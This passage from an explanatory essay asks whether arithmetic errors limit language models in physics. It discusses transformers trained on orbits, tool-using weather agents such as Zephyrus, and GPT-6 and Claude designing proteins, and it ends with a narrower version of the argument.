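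As a check, the researchers gave a simple nearest-neighbour method the true masses, positions and velocities, and the same search recovered Newton's law from its predictions in all five samples. This comparison somewhat favours the simple method, because the transformer could not work out the planet's mass, m₂, from the positions. A planet is so much lighter than its star that its mass has almost no effect on its orbit. To compensate, the researchers included two true force values from each test system in the fine-tuning data, which is enough in principle to determine m₁ × m₂. They also trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motion does reveal the masses, but the formula was still wrong.

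They also ran a broader test that did not depend on force, which they call an inductive bias probe. They made 100 small datasets in which the right answer was a simple function of the system's state (its masses, relative positions and velocities). They fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each dataset and compared the copies' answers on new orbits. If the model relied on the state, orbits in similar states should get similar answers, but it often gave different answers for similar states and similar answers for very different ones.

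Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, and had to predict the remaining forces. The prompt did not identify the numbers as forces. Most of the answers were poor, although the calculation is short once one recognises that the force times the squared distance from the star is constant. In the example prompt, the force is 0.0000291 when the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01). The squared distance there is 728, and multiplying the two gives 0.0212. At (−20.28, −15.66) the squared distance is 657, so the force must be 0.0212 / 657 = 0.0000323. The models' training text almost certainly included Newton's law, so they probably failed because they did not recognise that it applied. The test covered only five solar systems, and the models date from 2025, so current ones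 may do better.

### Which design choices produce a force

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that the orbit model failed because of three design choices the researchers made.

The first is dividing the coordinates into bins. As with other binned values, the network has to learn which bins are next to each other. In the trained network that Vafa and colleagues released, a linear probe could only roughly recover a coordinate from its vector (R² = 0.86, where 1 is a perfect fit). Points on a circular orbit formed four blurred clouds. The force depends on distance, and a network can't compute distances accurately if it doesn't represent positions accurately.

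To measure the effect of the bins, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers on simple waves. With D for the amount of training data and V for the number of bins, the error in the learned map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × D^(−1.15) × V^1.33

By this formula, going from 128 bins to 7,000 takes about 100 times more data for an equally good map, but the formula was fitted only to networks with 64 to 1,024 bins.

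The bins also hide the evidence of the force itself. Over short time steps Δt, an orbit follows

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + Δt² × acceleration

Only the last term involves gravity. For a planet as far from a Sun-like star as the Earth is from the Sun, with weekly steps, this term is 0.0145 astronomical units (AU), where 1 AU is that distance. Each bin is 0.0143 AU wide, so gravity's effect over one step is about one bin. At ten times the distance, the effect is a hundred times smaller and is lost to rounding, so the network has to combine many positions to detect any curvature. This is much less of a problem with six-month steps.

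Feeding in continuous coordinates avoids the bins but lets errors grow again. When Liu and colleagues did this, the predicted planet often fell into the star or flew away during a rollout. Their second design choice was to add random noise to the input positions during training, so that the network learns to continue from slightly wrong positions. With a well-chosen amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better forecasts than bins at every amount of data they tested.

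Even then, how precisely the network represented forces depended on how many past positions it could use. With 100 positions, a linear probe recovered the force with an R² of only about 0.9, but it recovered the size and shape of the orbit's ellipse with an R² of 0.998. With only two positions, the R² was 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse.

The formula above shows why. Suppose a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 has an acceleration of 1 and moves from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0) in a time step of 0.2. Without gravity, it would move next to (1.020, 0.199). Gravity pulls it back by 0.2² × 1 = 0.04, to (0.980, 0.199), which is on the circle. A network that receives only two positions has to compute this pull, while one that receives 100 can fit an ellipse to them and continue along it.

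This problem is easier than the original one because every star in these simulations has the same mass, so the acceleration depends only on the planet's position. Vafa and colleagues varied the masses. A probe shows only that the force can be read from the network's vectors, and the network may not use it. Still, the experiment shows that a transformer can learn to represent a force without a built-in formula for gravity.

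### Can a forecaster do without the law?

Neither experiment directly supports the argument from arithmetic errors, because the networks learned from simulated orbits rather than text, and nobody tested their arithmetic.

Tests by Liu and colleagues weaken the claim that good forecasts require the right law. The networks that fitted ellipses made more accurate long forecasts than the ones that represented forces, because a curve through many points is less sensitive to an error in any one of them. Similarly, astronomers used the elliptical orbits Kepler published in 1609 to predict the planets well for decades before Newton explained the ellipses in 1687.

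Vafa and colleagues found something similar in models trained to predict the next move in the board game Othello. When they fine-tuned one to reconstruct the board, it often got some squares wrong, but the legal moves on its incorrect board frequently matched the true ones. Training had preserved mainly the information the model needed to predict the next move.

A law becomes important when conditions change. In 1846, astronomers found Neptune by using Newton's law to work out what was disturbing the orbit of Uranus, which they could not have done by continuing Uranus's ellipse. The learned weather models that underestimated record-breaking heat and the video models that misjudged balls moving at unfamiliar speeds had similar trouble with conditions outside their training data. Liu and colleagues expect a network that represents forces to perform better in unfamiliar situations, but they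 call this speculation and did not test it.

So knowing the physical law matters little when the future resembles the training data, but it matters a lot for predicting what would happen under new conditions. Good arithmetic isn't enough for those predictions, since a model could calculate perfectly with the wrong formula.

### Leaving the calculation to software

When a language model uses tools, other software does most of the calculation, whereas the argument from arithmetic errors assumes that the model does it. *Zephyrus* (Varambally, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system for weather science. A language model receives a question and writes Python code that can look up past weather in the ERA5 reanalysis, find places on a map and query historical averages. The code can also run Stormer, a specialised weather transformer, or a simplified physics-based climate model.

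One of the two versions tested writes a complete program and reports its output, with up to 20 attempts to fix errors. The other works in stages, examining each result before it writes more code. For comparison, each language model also answered the benchmark's 2,230 questions without tools or weather data.

GPT-5-Mini answered 17% of questions correctly without tools, 58.5% with a single program, and 61.2% when it worked in stages. The other four language models also improved by large margins. The comparison exaggerates how much the tools help with calculation, because a model without data can't work out the temperature over a particular city on a particular day, however good its arithmetic is.

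The results by difficulty are more informative. The ranges cover the tool-using versions of all five language models.

| Difficulty | Typical task | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Look up a value or find where it was highest | 76–91% |
| Medium | Forecast a value at a place, or combine several analyses | 49–64% |
| Hard | Detect extreme events or write a forecast report | 14–38% |

The hard and easy tasks use the same software for calculations, so arithmetic errors can't explain most of the drop. The language model has to decide which data matter, which tool to run and what the output means. GPT-5.2's written forecasts for the mainland United States scored 0.43 on average, where 1 means full agreement with an expert's report. All the models failed completely at global climate forecasts for the next three months, but that is a hard problem for any method, and Stormer is designed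 for much shorter forecasts. The language models also predate GPT-6, and Varambally and colleagues deliberately kept their agents simple, so a newer system could probably score much higher.

### Designing proteins with reasoning and code

In recent work on proteins, the language model does more of the design itself. A protein binds to a target when their shapes and chemistry fit together, so a designer has to predict where the protein's atoms will be. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, GPT-6 models designed proteins using reasoning and general-purpose code.

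A Chinese technology news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), describes how GPT-6.2 approached one target, a receptor called IL-7Rα. The model first proposed two ways a small protein might attach to the receptor, then wrote and ran code to explore shapes and chemical building blocks that would support them. Across five targets, GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional structures, and specialised models supplied the sequences of building blocks and chose which candidates to test. In the laboratory, 35 of 322 designs (10.9%) bound to their targets.

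For comparison, the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised model for designing protein structures, reported a success rate of 19%. The targets and selection methods may differ, so this comparison is rough. On MotifBench, a computer test of designs built around a required structural feature, OpenAI's newest internal model succeeded in 43.7% of cases and RFdiffusion in 27.8%. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion.

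The successes were uneven. A Japanese summary, oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), lists 18 successful designs for one target but only one for another. It also notes that the models are weak at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence, a task closer to forecasting than design is. It adds that memorised examples may have raised some benchmark scores.

Language models can also leave the design itself to specialised tools. *Claude designed proteins that worked in a real lab* (Vonk, 2026) describes an experiment by Anthropic in which Claude chose and ran existing protein-design models. Of 1,320 designs, 354 (27%) bound to their targets. Again, the targets were different, so the result doesn't show that using specialised tools is better.

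These results are hard to reconcile with the view that arithmetic errors make language models useless for physical problems. But protein design can tolerate an unusually high failure rate. If each design has an independent 10.9% chance of binding, a batch of 20 has a 90% chance of containing at least one that binds (1 − 0.891²⁰), and laboratory tests can identify it. A weather forecaster has to warn people about a storm before finding out which of 20 forecasts was right.

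### The version of the argument that survives

Arithmetic errors, then, are not evidence against every use of a language model in physics. They matter most when the model writes measured values digit by digit, with no calculating software and no later check. Even then, they become a serious obstacle only if the task magnifies small errors or requires a very large number of values to be right. A narrower argument takes these conditions into account:

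1. Text-trained models that write out numbers without tools get some of them wrong, and occasionally by a large amount.
2. Some physical tasks leave little room for error, and nothing corrects a mistake once the model has made it.

Therefore, text-trained models working in this way will do poorly at those tasks.

Arithmetic errors most clearly predict failure when a language model writes a ten-day global weather forecast as text. The forecast involves millions of values at every step, errors grow from one step to the next, and no new observations arrive to correct them. Long forecasts of turbulent flow are similar.

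The narrower argument also applies to small differences between large numbers. The Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre and gives off nearly as much heat, and the difference of roughly 1 watt determines how fast the planet warms. An error of 1.1% in either number is 2.6 watts, more than the difference itself. Normalising the inputs would help only if ordinary software did the subtraction. If the model had to calculate both flows and subtract them, it could easily predict cooling instead of warming.

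The argument from arithmetic errors is much weaker for short forecasts of a few values, for systems that settle down over time, and for robots that measure their position after every movement. It doesn't apply to transformers trained on physical data to output continuous measurements, because they don't write numbers as digits. Researchers can test whether text-trained weights improve such a transformer by comparing it with one that started from random weights, but not by scoring its arithmetic.

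Arithmetic scores might still help someone choose between language models for prompt-only forecasting. Researchers could check by testing many models on short sums and on forecasts of the same simulated system, to see whether the models that calculate better also forecast better. They would need to compare models of similar size and training, because a larger model may be better at both even if skill at arithmetic doesn't help it forecast.
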